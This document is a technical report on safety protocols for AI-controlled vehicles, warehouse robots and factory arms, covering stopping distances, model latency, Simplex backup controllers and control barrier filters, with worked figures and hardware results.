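# Deploying AI Safety Protocols on Vehicles, Warehouse Robots and Factory Machines: The Practical Limits

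## What a safety protocol on a physical machine consists of

A safety protocol for an AI-controlled machine is the set of checks, overrides, fallbacks and human interventions meant to keep the machine from causing harm. Engineers build such protocols for driverless cars, robots that carry goods around warehouses, and robot arms and humanoids in factories. Much of the equipment is older than the AI. Factories have used fences and stop buttons to make robots safer for decades, and a modern protocol usually includes both.

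The newer part is the software that picks the movements. A conventional industrial robot repeats a sequence that a programmer typed in or taught it by hand. The newer machines run a learned controller, which is software that chooses the machine's actions and is trained on data rather than written as explicit rules. The industry calls the older robots "deterministic" and the new ones "probabilistic", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. An engineer can read a conventional robot's program and work out where the arm will go, but nobody can do that reliably with a large neural network, so safety depends more on checks that run while the machine works.

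### Three machines, and some vocabulary

A driverless taxi works on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, has covered 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, that underlies the Driver that controls the car, the simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that looks for weaknesses in its driving.

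A mobile robot in a warehouse carries goods from place to place, finds its own way and steers round obstacles. It has no seat or driver. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace-safety agency's technical manual, lists the obvious danger that the robot will drive into a worker. Companies can also mount an arm on such a robot or run many robots as a fleet.

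The factory machine is either an arm fixed in place or a humanoid. Humanoids have only begun to arrive in factories. Agility, an Oregon company, has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, Mint reports, and some makers' models now weigh nearly 200 pounds.

A robot arm's swinging forearm is a hazard, meaning a condition that may cause harm. Risk is how likely and how severe that harm is. A locked fence around the arm makes the risk small but does not remove the hazard. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, defines both words this way. It also uses the term "intervention authority" for who or what may modify, reject or replace an action. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the machine at work and raises an alarm when the machine breaks a set condition, may have no such authority.

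A safety function is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when someone steps within its reach. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the warehouse and factory machines but leaves the taxi to vehicle law. It defines the term slightly more broadly, as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure *could* increase the risk. Under both definitions, the software that caps the arm's speed near people is a safety function, unlike the software that steers the arm towards a part, which is ordinary control.

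The safe state is the condition to which the protocol brings a machine when something goes wrong. For a robot arm, this is usually standstill. For an automated vehicle, it is called the minimal risk condition, for example being parked outside the traffic lane. Which state is safe can depend on what has just happened. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian across the street because the perception software misclassified the situation and the planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was.

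Last, the operating domain is the range of places, speeds, weather and tasks a system is approved for. The EU regulation sets a similar limit for machines whose behaviour evolves by itself. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond a "defined task and movement space".

### From sensor to motor

Suppose a worker tells a factory arm to put a bracket in a tray. Cameras photograph the bench and joint encoders measure the arm's posture, each at its own rate and with its own delay. The instruction, images and measurements go to a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot motions. The model outputs a short batch of movements, and control software converts each one into setpoints, which are target positions or speeds for the joints. The motor drives supply the current to reach those setpoints, the arm moves, and the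 cameras record the changed scene.

These jobs can run on separate computers. In an example layout from Gao and colleagues, the model runs on a graphics processor, a microcontroller with a real-time operating system (one built to run tasks at predictable times) checks state and setpoints, and the drives regulate current.

A protocol can limit the task before anything moves. The taxi can be given a list of permitted streets and conditions, and the arm's range can be limited with steel blocks. OSHA distinguishes the maximum space an arm could reach from the restricted space to which limiting devices confine it. The restricted space must include the distance the arm still travels after a limiting device acts.

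After the model proposes a batch of movements, a separate program can check the plan as a whole, for example whether the path to the tray passes through somebody's hand. Waymo (2026) writes that a separate AI-based safety system on its cars monitors every trajectory the driving software proposes. The company presents this as its answer to models that go straight from camera pixels to steering commands, whose decisions engineers find hard to explain.

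Further along, a safety filter checks each proposed command and changes or replaces it if it would lead to an unsafe state. As Gao and colleagues point out, a robot can be inside its position limit and already be moving too fast to stop before crossing it, so a filter that checks only the current position acts too late. If the learned controller itself can no longer be trusted, a backup controller can take over. This is a simple, well-understood program with a limited task, such as drawing the arm back to a rest position or bringing the taxi to the roadside.

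The emergency stop acts near the end of the path, regardless of the task the arm was carrying out. A human can intervene at almost any point, by approving the task, pressing the stop or restarting the machine afterwards. With the taxi, that person may be miles away, either advising the vehicle while it controls its own motion (remote assistance) or controlling the motion directly (remote driving).

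The later a check comes on this path, the less information it has. A plan check that uses camera images may be able to tell a hand from a bracket, while a motor drive has only currents and positions, but late checks are fast and simple. Gao and colleagues compare a robot that crushes a cup with one that reaches for the place where the cup used to be. The damage may be similar. A force sensor can catch the crushing, and a timestamp on the position estimate can reveal that it is out of date, but neither will show that the robot has misunderstood its task. One good check is therefore not enough, and several in a row protect less than they appear to if they all depend on the same early mistake. Yang and colleagues describe how an upstream error spreads by altering the inputs to later stages.

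### Machine safety without AI

An ordinary robot cell without AI already has a protocol of sorts. A fence surrounds the robot, and an interlock on the gate stops the robot when the gate opens and prevents it from starting until the gate is closed. If a person could get from the gate to the arm before the arm stops, the EU regulation also calls for a lock that keeps the gate shut until the danger has passed. Where parts must go in and out, a light curtain covers the gap. It is a row of light beams, and the robot stops if anything breaks one. Laser scanners and safety mats do the same for areas of floor.

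If a component of one of these devices is missing or fails, the regulation requires that the machine stop or be unable to start, so a broken wire should have the same effect as an open gate. The regulation makes the emergency stop a backup to the other safeguards and never a substitute for them, which is sensible because the button helps only if somebody notices the trouble and reaches it in time. Once pressed, the button stays engaged until someone releases it, and releasing it permits a restart but does not trigger one.

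People sometimes have to work inside the fence with the power on. OSHA describes a manual mode for this, in which the robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second and the worker holds an enabling device, a switch that allows motion only in its middle position. The robot stops if the worker lets go of the switch or clenches it in fright. Other installations replace much of the fence with sensors that slow the robot as a person approaches and stop it before contact, or with limits on force and speed that keep a bump from injuring anyone. Their protection depends largely on software settings, which an inspector cannot see by walking round the machine.

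These measures cover some phases of a robot's life better than others. OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than normal operation. Yang and colleagues report a similar accident with a newer machine, a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control and damaged equipment during testing in July 2025.

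Machine builders keep safety functions separate from the program that moves the robot. Under OSHA's definition, a limiting device stops the robot independently of the control program and the application programs. One reason for the separation is that normal control can go wrong through software errors, radio interference, or one program calling another that runs the arm at a different speed. If the stop were part of the same program, a single fault could both start the wrong movement and disable the stop.

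The other reason is that engineers can thoroughly test a function as small as "stop when the gate opens" and give it a performance level, a grade that limits how often it may fail dangerously. They often run it on a safety PLC, an industrial controller with redundant, self-checking hardware. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the finished installation around it. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the 2025 edition spells out requirements for safety functions that the old edition left implicit.

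Engineers have no equally established way to grade a neural network that picks up brackets, which is the best argument for keeping the separation when a machine uses AI. The EU regulation takes the same approach. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine, even while it is learning, may change settings in a way that could create a hazard.

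AI also creates pressure to connect the safety system to the system that performs the task. A fence works without any information about the robot's task, but a humanoid that shares an aisle with people would hardly move if it stopped for every person in view. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal, in the report that Mint carried, that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". Waymo's trajectory monitor is separate from the driving software and is itself an AI system. Designs like these keep two systems, but they are less simple than the old safety functions, whose simplicity made them easy to verify. Sharing data also makes the two systems less independent. Gao and colleagues warn that one stale estimate of the robot's state can affect both planning and filtering.

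### What a protocol on paper takes for granted

Drawn as boxes and arrows, a protocol of this kind tends to rest on seven assumptions, few of which anyone writes down.

- The check finishes in time. Some robots carry out a whole batch of movements without taking in new images, so if a hand enters the workspace after the last picture, the check may approve a grasp that was safe only when the camera took it.

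- A stop is always available. Cut the power to a two-legged humanoid and it can fall on whoever is standing beside it.

- The protocol can intercept the command. Under what OSHA defines as single point of control, no other source can override motion that began at one source, say a programmer's handheld panel. The EU regulation has a similar rule for machines with several control positions and exempts stop controls from it, so a filter that someone adds later might be able to halt the arm and still have no way of correcting its path.

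- The human reviewer is paying attention. A supervisor whose screen has shown nothing but harmless plans all morning may approve the next one unread. The regulation asks designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, but a person who approves plans all day is doing exactly that.

- Somebody knows the failure rates. A robot that gets through 20 trials without a failure looks dependable, yet Gao and colleagues calculate that at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, or about one attempt in seven.

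- The software stays as tested. Halfway through an update, some robots in a warehouse fleet run the new model and others the old one, and a check that engineers tuned on one version meets the output of the other. Safety settings can change too. OSHA suggests comparing their checksums, short codes computed from the settings, to find out whether they have changed since the last inspection.

- Interventions cost nothing. A dirty sensor can halt a robot when nobody is in danger, which is a false stop, and somebody then has to go and deal with it, often under pressure to get production moving again. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was still in automatic mode. With the reflector clean, the sensor gave the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

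## Reaction time and stopping distance

A machine keeps moving while a safety check runs, and so does the person in front of it. The longer the check takes, the more clear space the machine needs, whether on a factory floor or on the road ahead of a taxi.

The delay begins before any AI runs. A camera has to expose and read out an image, a computer has to process it, the result may have to cross a network, and then the brakes have to bring the machine to rest. Wu, Shen and colleagues timed several of these steps on a real robot in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026). The camera's timestamps were off by about 18 milliseconds (ms), the image took another 33 ms to reach the computer, the model needed 62 ms on a desktop graphics card, and the arm followed a command after 15 ms. The total was about 127 ms, excluding preprocessing, network transfer and queues. They then cut the model's time to 22 ms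 by having it refine each batch of movements in two passes instead of the usual ten. The total was still 88 ms because the camera and arm delays did not change.

### How far away a person has to be

A robot without a fence has to be able to stop before somebody reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, gives a formula for the distance this takes, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has absorbed it:

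S = h(T + B) + vT + D + A

Here h is the speed at which the person approaches, v is the robot's speed towards the person, T is the reaction time, B is the braking time and D is the distance the robot covers while braking. The reaction time runs from the moment the person comes within the sensor's range until the brakes engage. It includes any processing on a remote server, as *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) states. A is the total allowance for how far a hand can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

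This example assumes a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a figure that *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) attributes to ISO 13855. The robot moves at 1 m/s and brakes in 0.3 s over 0.15 m, with allowances of 0.3 m. The first column below uses a reaction time of 0.1 s, and the second adds 0.5 s for a slow AI check.

| | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
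| Person's travel, h(T + B) | 0.64 m | 1.44 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, vT | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Robot's stopping distance, D | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances, A | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| **Separation, S** | **1.19 m** | **2.49 m** |

Every extra 100 ms of delay adds 26 cm to the distance needed between the person and the robot, because they approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. Better brakes cannot make up for the slow check, because the arm would need 1.86 m even if it stopped instantly.

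Published examples give shorter distances, mostly because they assume quick reactions and slow or small robots. The 2022 paper calculates about 0.8 m for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 m for the larger UR10e with a reaction time of 4 ms, but omits the allowances for the sensor that detects the person. It also combines a speed of 5 m/s with a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm, but an arm braking evenly from 5 m/s would travel 250 mm in that time. The same survey notes that 1.6 m/s is the default when the person's speed is not measured, so a system that measures it can justify a smaller distance around somebody standing still.

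The formula also works in reverse. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives from it the highest speed a robot may have at a given distance from a person. If the robot brakes evenly at a rate a, that speed is

v = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − A)) − aT − h

The robot in the table brakes at about 3.3 m/s². With a person 2 m away, it could move at 1.8 m/s if it reacts in 0.1 s, but only at 0.63 m/s if a slow check delays its reaction to 0.6 s. With the slow check, the robot would already have to be stationary when the person is 1.19 m away, because the person covers 0.96 m before the brakes engage and the allowances add 0.3 m. A slow check therefore requires either more floor space or a lower speed.

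For a car at 65 mph, or 29 m/s, the distances are much longer. The car travels about 7.3 m during a reaction time of 0.25 s, and a half-second AI check adds 14.5 m. At 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it then needs 60 m to brake to a stop. A car that reacts in 0.25 s therefore stops just short of an obstacle 68 m away, but with the extra half second it hits the obstacle at about 31 mph.

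### How long the models take

The half second in these examples is realistic. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 openly available vision-language-action models on the Jetson AGX Thor, Nvidia's onboard computer for robots. One call, from camera image to a batch of movements, took between 77 ms and 6.3 s. The time depended mainly on how many steps the model has to run one after another, and model size explained at most 15% of the variation. The slowest model, VLA-0, generates its movements as 208 pieces of text in sequence, while the fastest, X-VLA, refines the whole batch together in a few passes.

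Hardware and software matter as much as the choice of model. Several of the 2026 measurements use π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence. *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) measures it on an older gaming card. The last column below shows how much separation each call would add, at the closing speed of 2.6 m/s used above, if the robot had to wait for the call before braking.

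| Model and hardware | Time per call | Added separation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Jetson Thor, optimised | 44 ms | 0.11 m | Xu and colleagues |
| π0.5, RTX 4090 D | 62 ms | 0.16 m | Wu and colleagues |
| X-VLA, Jetson Thor | 77 ms | 0.20 m | Xu and colleagues |
| π0.5, RTX 3080 | 221 ms | 0.57 m | Liu and Thapa Magar |
| π0.5, Jetson Thor, unoptimised | 405 ms | 1.05 m | Xu and colleagues |
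| VLA-0, Jetson Thor | 6.3 s | 16.4 m | Xu and colleagues |

Progress has been quick. In December 2025, *ActionFlow* (2025) reported that typical models ran at 3 to 5 calls per second on this class of hardware, while smooth motion needs 20 to 30. A time of 44 ms per call corresponds to about 23 calls per second. But the 44 ms run produces a shorter batch of movements than the 405 ms run, and the software behind it exists for only two of the 18 models. Speeding up a model can also change its behaviour. After one of the milder optimisations, π0.5 sometimes gave the opposite gripper command for the same image, so an engineer who adopts the faster version has to retest it.

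Published rates often cover only part of the path from camera to action. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 32 calls per second on a desktop graphics card, but the timing starts with images already in the card's memory and excludes input preparation and communication. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that one driving model on a University of Wisconsin–Madison test car took 1.03 s for inference but 1.50 s from camera frame to finished plan. Because the car keeps following a plan until the next one arrives, the image behind the plan in use was typically 2.26 s old. In that time, a car covers 9 m at 4 m/s, the highest speed in these trials, and would cover 66 m at 65 mph.

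A slow model is not dangerous by itself. The separation formula counts only delays on the path from the sensor to the brake, so if a laser scanner stops the arm directly, the speed of the model that picks up brackets doesn't affect the required distance. The model's delay matters when the decision to stop needs the AI, for instance to tell a hand from a bracket. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a safety filter that accepts its rules in ordinary language. The filter exceeded its 50 ms time limit more than fourfold, but the experiments still came out well because the simulator paused until the filter had finished.

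### Why the worst case sets the distance

Suppose a check takes 0.1 s in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 0.6 s in the other. The average is 0.1005 s, for which the formula gives a distance of 1.19 m. But at ten checks a second, the slow case occurs about once every 100 seconds, and a person who walks in at that moment needs 2.49 m. Either the distance must allow for the longest possible delay, or the machine must detect that an answer is late and start to stop without it.

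Published timings are little help in estimating that longest delay. Xu and colleagues report the median of up to 100 calls per model and the range excluding the fastest and slowest 5%. For the model OpenVLA-OFT, the median was 250 ms and the top of the range was 360 ms, and one call in 20 took longer than that. At ten calls a second, one in 20 is 1,800 an hour. Even if none of 100 calls overran, the true overrun rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Some models also take longer on some images because they generate more text before acting. Across 24 frames of a single task, one model's time varied by 122% of its median.

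Timing is less predictable when one processor does several jobs. *EdgePace* (2026) ran a language model or a vision-language model on the same Jetson computers that processed a robot's sensor data to track a target. With a standard inference program, the tracking task missed up to 35% of its deadlines. A scheduler that held the AI model back reduced the worst case to 7.5%, but also cut that model's output from 7.4 to 1.3 tokens (pieces of text) per second. On the Wisconsin car, three of five driving models exceeded their time limit once the onboard computer carried its normal load, although Huang and colleagues had timed them in the laboratory on the same type of graphics card.

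Sharing one processor among many robots is cheaper, and these systems are usually designed to meet service targets. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026) says a graphics card can serve a given number of robots if they run short of fresh movement commands no more than 1% of the time. That limit may be acceptable for throughput, but it would be a poor specification for a stop. Delay can reduce output even when nobody is at risk. In *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), an extra 200 ms before each response cut a parcel-handling robot's output by 29.6%.

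Networks add further delay, which also affects a remote operator watching the machine on a screen. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated response times for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. A datacentre processor would need about 3 ms to run the model. The robot would have its answer after 8 ms over Wi-Fi, 28 ms over 5G, and 273 ms over 4G with a distant datacentre. The calculations assume ideal software and a fixed delay on each network, so they leave out the dropped connections that produce the worst cases. They also show that the number of answers per second can be a misleading guide to reaction time. If the robot sends new images without waiting for replies, the 4G arrangement delivers 50 answers per second, but each is 273 ms old. An event just after one image is not captured until the next, so the worst-case reaction time is the interval between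 images plus the full delay.

### Commands that arrive too late

A late command was correct for a scene that has since changed, and how much harm it does depends on what else is going wrong. Liu and Thapa Magar ran π0.5 through 4,000 simulated tabletop tasks and counted a safety violation whenever the arm knocked a bystander object more than 2 cm or pressed with more than 150 newtons on something it should not. With the camera in its training position, 400 ms of extra delay raised the violation rate from 4.5% to 8%. With the camera turned 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. In one case, the arm handled either problem alone without trouble, but with both it swept across the table and knocked a bowl 19 cm.

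The result comes from one model in simulation, and the 60-degree turn is severe. If the result holds more widely, a manufacturer who tests delay only in tidy scenes, and awkward scenes only on a fast computer, will miss the combination of delay and awkward scenes that causes most of the harm.

The machine's behavior while it waits also matters. In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues set a time limit the model could not meet and made the car repeat its last command whenever the next plan was late. The car collided on 80 to 90% of routes. When they instead froze the camera image for up to 3 s but let the model keep replanning with the car's current speed and position, collisions stayed close to normal. The frozen images were a milder fault because they came only in bursts, but the difference makes sense, since a car that keeps repeating "steer left by five degrees" drifts further off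 course, while one following an old path can keep correcting its position on it.

On the real car, the three models that met a limit of 1.2 s from image to plan finished 14 of 15 trips along a 143 m route, and the two that missed it finished none of their ten. One of those two missed the limit by only 4 ms, so timing cannot fully explain the difference. Another model still completed the route when the team delayed its plans by an extra second, but failed when the extra delay was two seconds. This tolerance for delay was measured on a quiet road at 4 m/s and cannot be assumed on a motorway.

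### Which checks can run how often

Designers deal with slow models by running different parts of the system at different speeds. The arm works through one batch of movements while the model computes the next, which keeps the motion smooth. In Liu and Thapa Magar's set-up, each batch held 50 movements, enough for 2.5 s, and the model delivered a new batch every half second. With 400 ms of delay, some movements were based on images 850 ms old, and a person walks 1.36 m in that time. Longer batches give a slow model more time, but they also make the robot slower to respond to anything new, so safety has to depend on a faster mechanism.

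*LiteVLA-H* (2026) applies the same division within a single model for drones. The model produces a steering command in 51 ms and only occasionally describes the scene in words, which takes 150 to 165 ms. Gao and colleagues point out that slow planning and fast correction can coexist only if their outputs stay consistent.

The fastest checks compare values the motor drives already have, such as joint position, speed and force, with fixed limits. They can run in every control cycle, which lasts 10 ms on the Wisconsin car and 2 ms on the UR10e arm.

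How quickly a machine can check its distance to the nearest person depends on the sensor. At 30 images a second, the camera and arm that Wu and colleagues measured take about 99 ms in the worst case to wait for the next image, read it out and get the arm to respond. If the reaction time is 0.1 s, about 1 ms is left for computing. A check that uses such a camera therefore needs a longer distance, since working at a short distance requires a faster sensor and very simple processing.

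A learned check about as large as π0.5 could run about 20 times a second on current onboard hardware if optimised, and two or three times a second if not. The filter with rules in ordinary language runs fewer than five times a second. At those rates, a check can reject the next batch of movements before the arm starts on it, but it is too slow to be the only protection for a person near a moving arm. Models that reason at length are even slower, and the one in *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) spends about 10 s planning before the arm moves. A check of that kind can approve a task while the robot is standing still, but it cannot protect someone who walks up afterwards.

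## Filters that override unsafe commands

Before it passes a command to the machine, a safety filter has to determine whether the machine could still avoid an accident after executing it. If not, the filter can switch the machine to a backup controller or change the command.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, surrounds an untrusted controller with a monitor, a switch and a backup controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learned controller is the pupil. Each control cycle runs as follows:

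1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the machine would be, and how fast it would be moving, at the end of the cycle.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the switch lets the command through.
4. If not, the switch gives control to the backup controller.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) makes step 3 precise. A state is admissible if it is within every safety limit, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system within those limits indefinitely from there. For example, a warehouse robot that is 0.5 m from a pallet, moving at 2 m/s and able to brake at up to 2 m/s², is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything. The state is not recoverable, because the robot needs at least 1 m to stop.

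The monitor also has to allow for its own cycle time. Suppose it runs every 0.1 s and the robot can accelerate as hard as it brakes. Within one cycle, the robot could come 0.21 m closer and reach 2.2 m/s, and it would then need 1.21 m to stop. A monitor that allows for the worst possible command must therefore switch once the pallet is nearer than 1.42 m.

Returning control to the main controller also requires a rule, or the system could switch between the two controllers many times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the backup controller in charge for a minimum time so that the machine settles before the switch.

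The guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup controller run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault removes this protection if it crashes either one. Describing the recoverable states is usually the harder problem. One formula is enough for a robot braking in a straight line, but a humanoid has dozens of positions and speeds that affect one another. If engineers define the set of recoverable states too cautiously, the backup controller interrupts safe work.

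### Keeping an escape route ready

A predictive filter does not need a description of the whole region in advance. It adds a stopping manoeuvre to the end of the movement that the learned controller proposes, then checks whether the combined path stays clear of the reachable set, which is every place that nearby people and objects could reach in the same time. If it does, the robot carries out the first part of the movement and the filter stores the stopping manoeuvre. If not, the robot carries out the stopping manoeuvre that the filter stored earlier.

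The safety argument is that the robot starts with a checked manoeuvre and in each cycle either obtains a new one or uses the old one, so it never moves without a checked way to stop.

Many Simplex designs depend on a backup controller verified before deployment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes designs that make no assumptions about the backup controller and return to the last safe path that controller computed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace the earlier verification, so even a neural network can serve as the backup.

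The filter still needs a figure for how fast other things can move. A person who might set off at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 0.8 m of their starting point after half a second, so the filter has to treat that whole area as occupied.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching to a backup controller interrupts the task. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region, and require that

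dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, its rate of fall must approach zero as well, so it never becomes negative.

The filter then looks for the command u closest to what the learned controller asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_learned‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the machine's own limits

If the original command already meets the condition, it passes unchanged. For many machines the condition is linear in the command u, so choosing the command is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes the approach as minimally modifying an existing controller, and *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed it with cars in mind.

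For the warehouse robot, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the maximum braking. The robot needs v²/(2a) to stop, so the distance left over is

h = d − v²/(2a)

If the robot accelerates at u, then d shrinks at the rate v and the stopping distance grows at the rate vu/a. The barrier condition becomes −v − vu/a ≥ −αh, which gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The table shows the result for v = 2 m/s, a = 2 m/s² and α = 1 per second.

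| Distance to pallet, d | Distance left over, h | Limit on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | may speed up at 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | may hold its speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | must brake at 1 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | must brake at 1.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | must brake at 2 m/s² |

The barrier filter begins to slow the robot at 3 m, while the Simplex monitor above does nothing until 1.42 m and then brakes fully. At the edge of the safe region, the filter commands exactly the robot's maximum braking. A larger α delays the correction, and with α = 10 the robot could hold its speed until 1.2 m.

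### The same robot on a wet floor

Suppose the robot drives past a shelf at 2 m/s and a pallet comes into view 1.5 m ahead. The filter commands braking at 1.5 m/s², which would stop the robot in about 1.3 m on a dry floor. But the floor is wet, and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s². It now needs v²/(2a) = 4/2 = 2 m to stop, so it hits the pallet at 1 m/s.

The filter used the correct distance and speed, solved the optimisation and sent the right command for a robot that brakes at 2 m/s². Its log would show a positive safety margin when the collision was already unavoidable.

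The choice of α affects how much such an error matters. If the pallet had been visible from far away, the filter with α = 1 would have begun to brake at 3 m, and the robot would have stopped in time even on the wet floor. With α = 10, the robot would still have crashed. Tests in open aisles can therefore miss a wrong braking figure when α is set cautiously low, and the error may only show up when an obstacle appears at short range.

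Engineers could assume the wet-floor figure everywhere. The robot would then have to slow to 1.7 m/s or less at any corner that might hide a pallet 1.5 m away, and start slowing for visible obstacles at 4 m. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, examined how well barrier functions work when a machine's real motion differs from the model. The filter can correct a small error after measuring its effect in the next cycle, but this requires spare braking force, which the robot on the wet floor doesn't have.

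### What filters cost on real robots

Hardware tests in 2025 and 2026 show how filters affect both safety and the task. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) added a barrier filter to walking software for a Unitree H1 humanoid. The software had been trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It issued commands 40 times a second, and the filter corrected the motor torques 400 times a second to respect limits on joint position, joint speed, torque and contact between the robot's own limbs. The filter worked with accelerations because all these limits then become linear conditions.

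Violations on the real robot fell from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. Almost all of the improvement came from torque violations, which fell from 8.97 per second to zero. Joint-speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and with another version of the filter they rose to 1.32. In simulation, where the model of the robot was exact, both versions eliminated violations. The real humanoid's weight differed from that in its official model by over 8 kg, and the team could only partly correct the model. For such cases, their analysis guarantees only that if the error in acceleration never exceeds δ, a joint will exceed its speed limit by at most δ/λ, where λ is a constant in the filter that plays the same role as α.

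In simulated walking at aggressive speeds, the filter raised the humanoid's median time before a run ended from 2.59 to 3.10 s. The unfiltered runs ended when the robot exceeded a joint limit or hit itself, while every filtered run ended in a fall. The filter therefore protected the robot from damaging itself, and none of its conditions concerned people nearby.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested a predictive safety filter on a Franka robot arm working near people. The arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand and put a fork into a mouth, though the counted feeding trials used a printed face instead of a person. It ran diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and produce movements by gradually refining random noise, and in one task a small vision-language-action model. The filter turned each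 batch of movements into a timed path and checked it up to 1,000 times a second, but it could only slow or stop the arm along that path, not steer it off the path.

Without the filter, the arm exceeded its safety limits in every trial, for an average of 56% of the time. These limits were strict, and some concerned the energy of a possible impact, so a violation did not mean an injury. With the filter, the arm never exceeded the limits, and task success was 80%, compared with 79% without it.

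A barrier filter did much worse in the sorting task, with 43% success against 80% for the path-following filter and 77% with no filter. It steered the arm away from the person and into positions that were not in the demonstrations, and the policy often failed to recover. Even the mathematically smallest change to a command can therefore put the controller in a situation it was not trained for. Römer and colleagues also gave their policies no speed measurements, so that slowing the arm would not produce inputs unlike those in the demonstrations.

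To prepare commands for the path-following filter, the team converted the policy's hand movements into joint movements. This conversion alone reduced success on three simulated tasks from 91% to 70%, a loss that the filter's hardware figures do not show. Turning the filter on then made little difference, so a company that compares only "filter on" with "filter off" would miss the 21-percentage-point loss.

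Nobody has a formula for some of the dangers robots face. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. People labelled camera images as showing a spill or not, and the team used the labels to train a network to score how safely the robot could continue after a given movement. With yes-or-no labels, the score hardly changed until a spill was imminent, so the team trained it to change gradually. The filter scored thousands of possible movements and chose an acceptable one close to what the policy had proposed.

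In 60 trials of each design, the arm without a filter spilled the sweets in 62% of trials. A switching filter and the new filter both prevented every spill, but the switching filter left the bag on the table in 62% of trials.

| Filter | Safety problem, before → after | Task result, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, humanoid (Muraccioli and colleagues) | 10.04 → 0.80 violations per second | 2.6 → 3.1 s before the run ended, in simulation |
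| Path-following, arm near people (Römer and colleagues) | unsafe 56% → 0% of the time | 79% → 80% success |
| Barrier, sorting task only (Römer and colleagues) | not reported | 77% → 43% success |
| Switching, bag of sweets (Nakamura and colleagues) | 62% → 0% spills | 38% → 38% success |
| Learned barrier, bag of sweets (Nakamura and colleagues) | 62% → 0% spills | 38% → 80% success |

Success with the bag rose because the original policy had learned both good and bad grasps, and the filter steered it to the good ones. The filter would not help a policy that had no good alternative. From the most difficult starting position, the robot left the bag on the table in 60% of trials even with the learned barrier. There were no spills in 60 trials, but the true spill rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, and Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

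In these results, whether barriers work better than switches depends on the task. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues for Simplex on machines with little computing power, on the grounds that reachability checks take a lot of computation and safety filters can chatter (their corrections jump back and forth).

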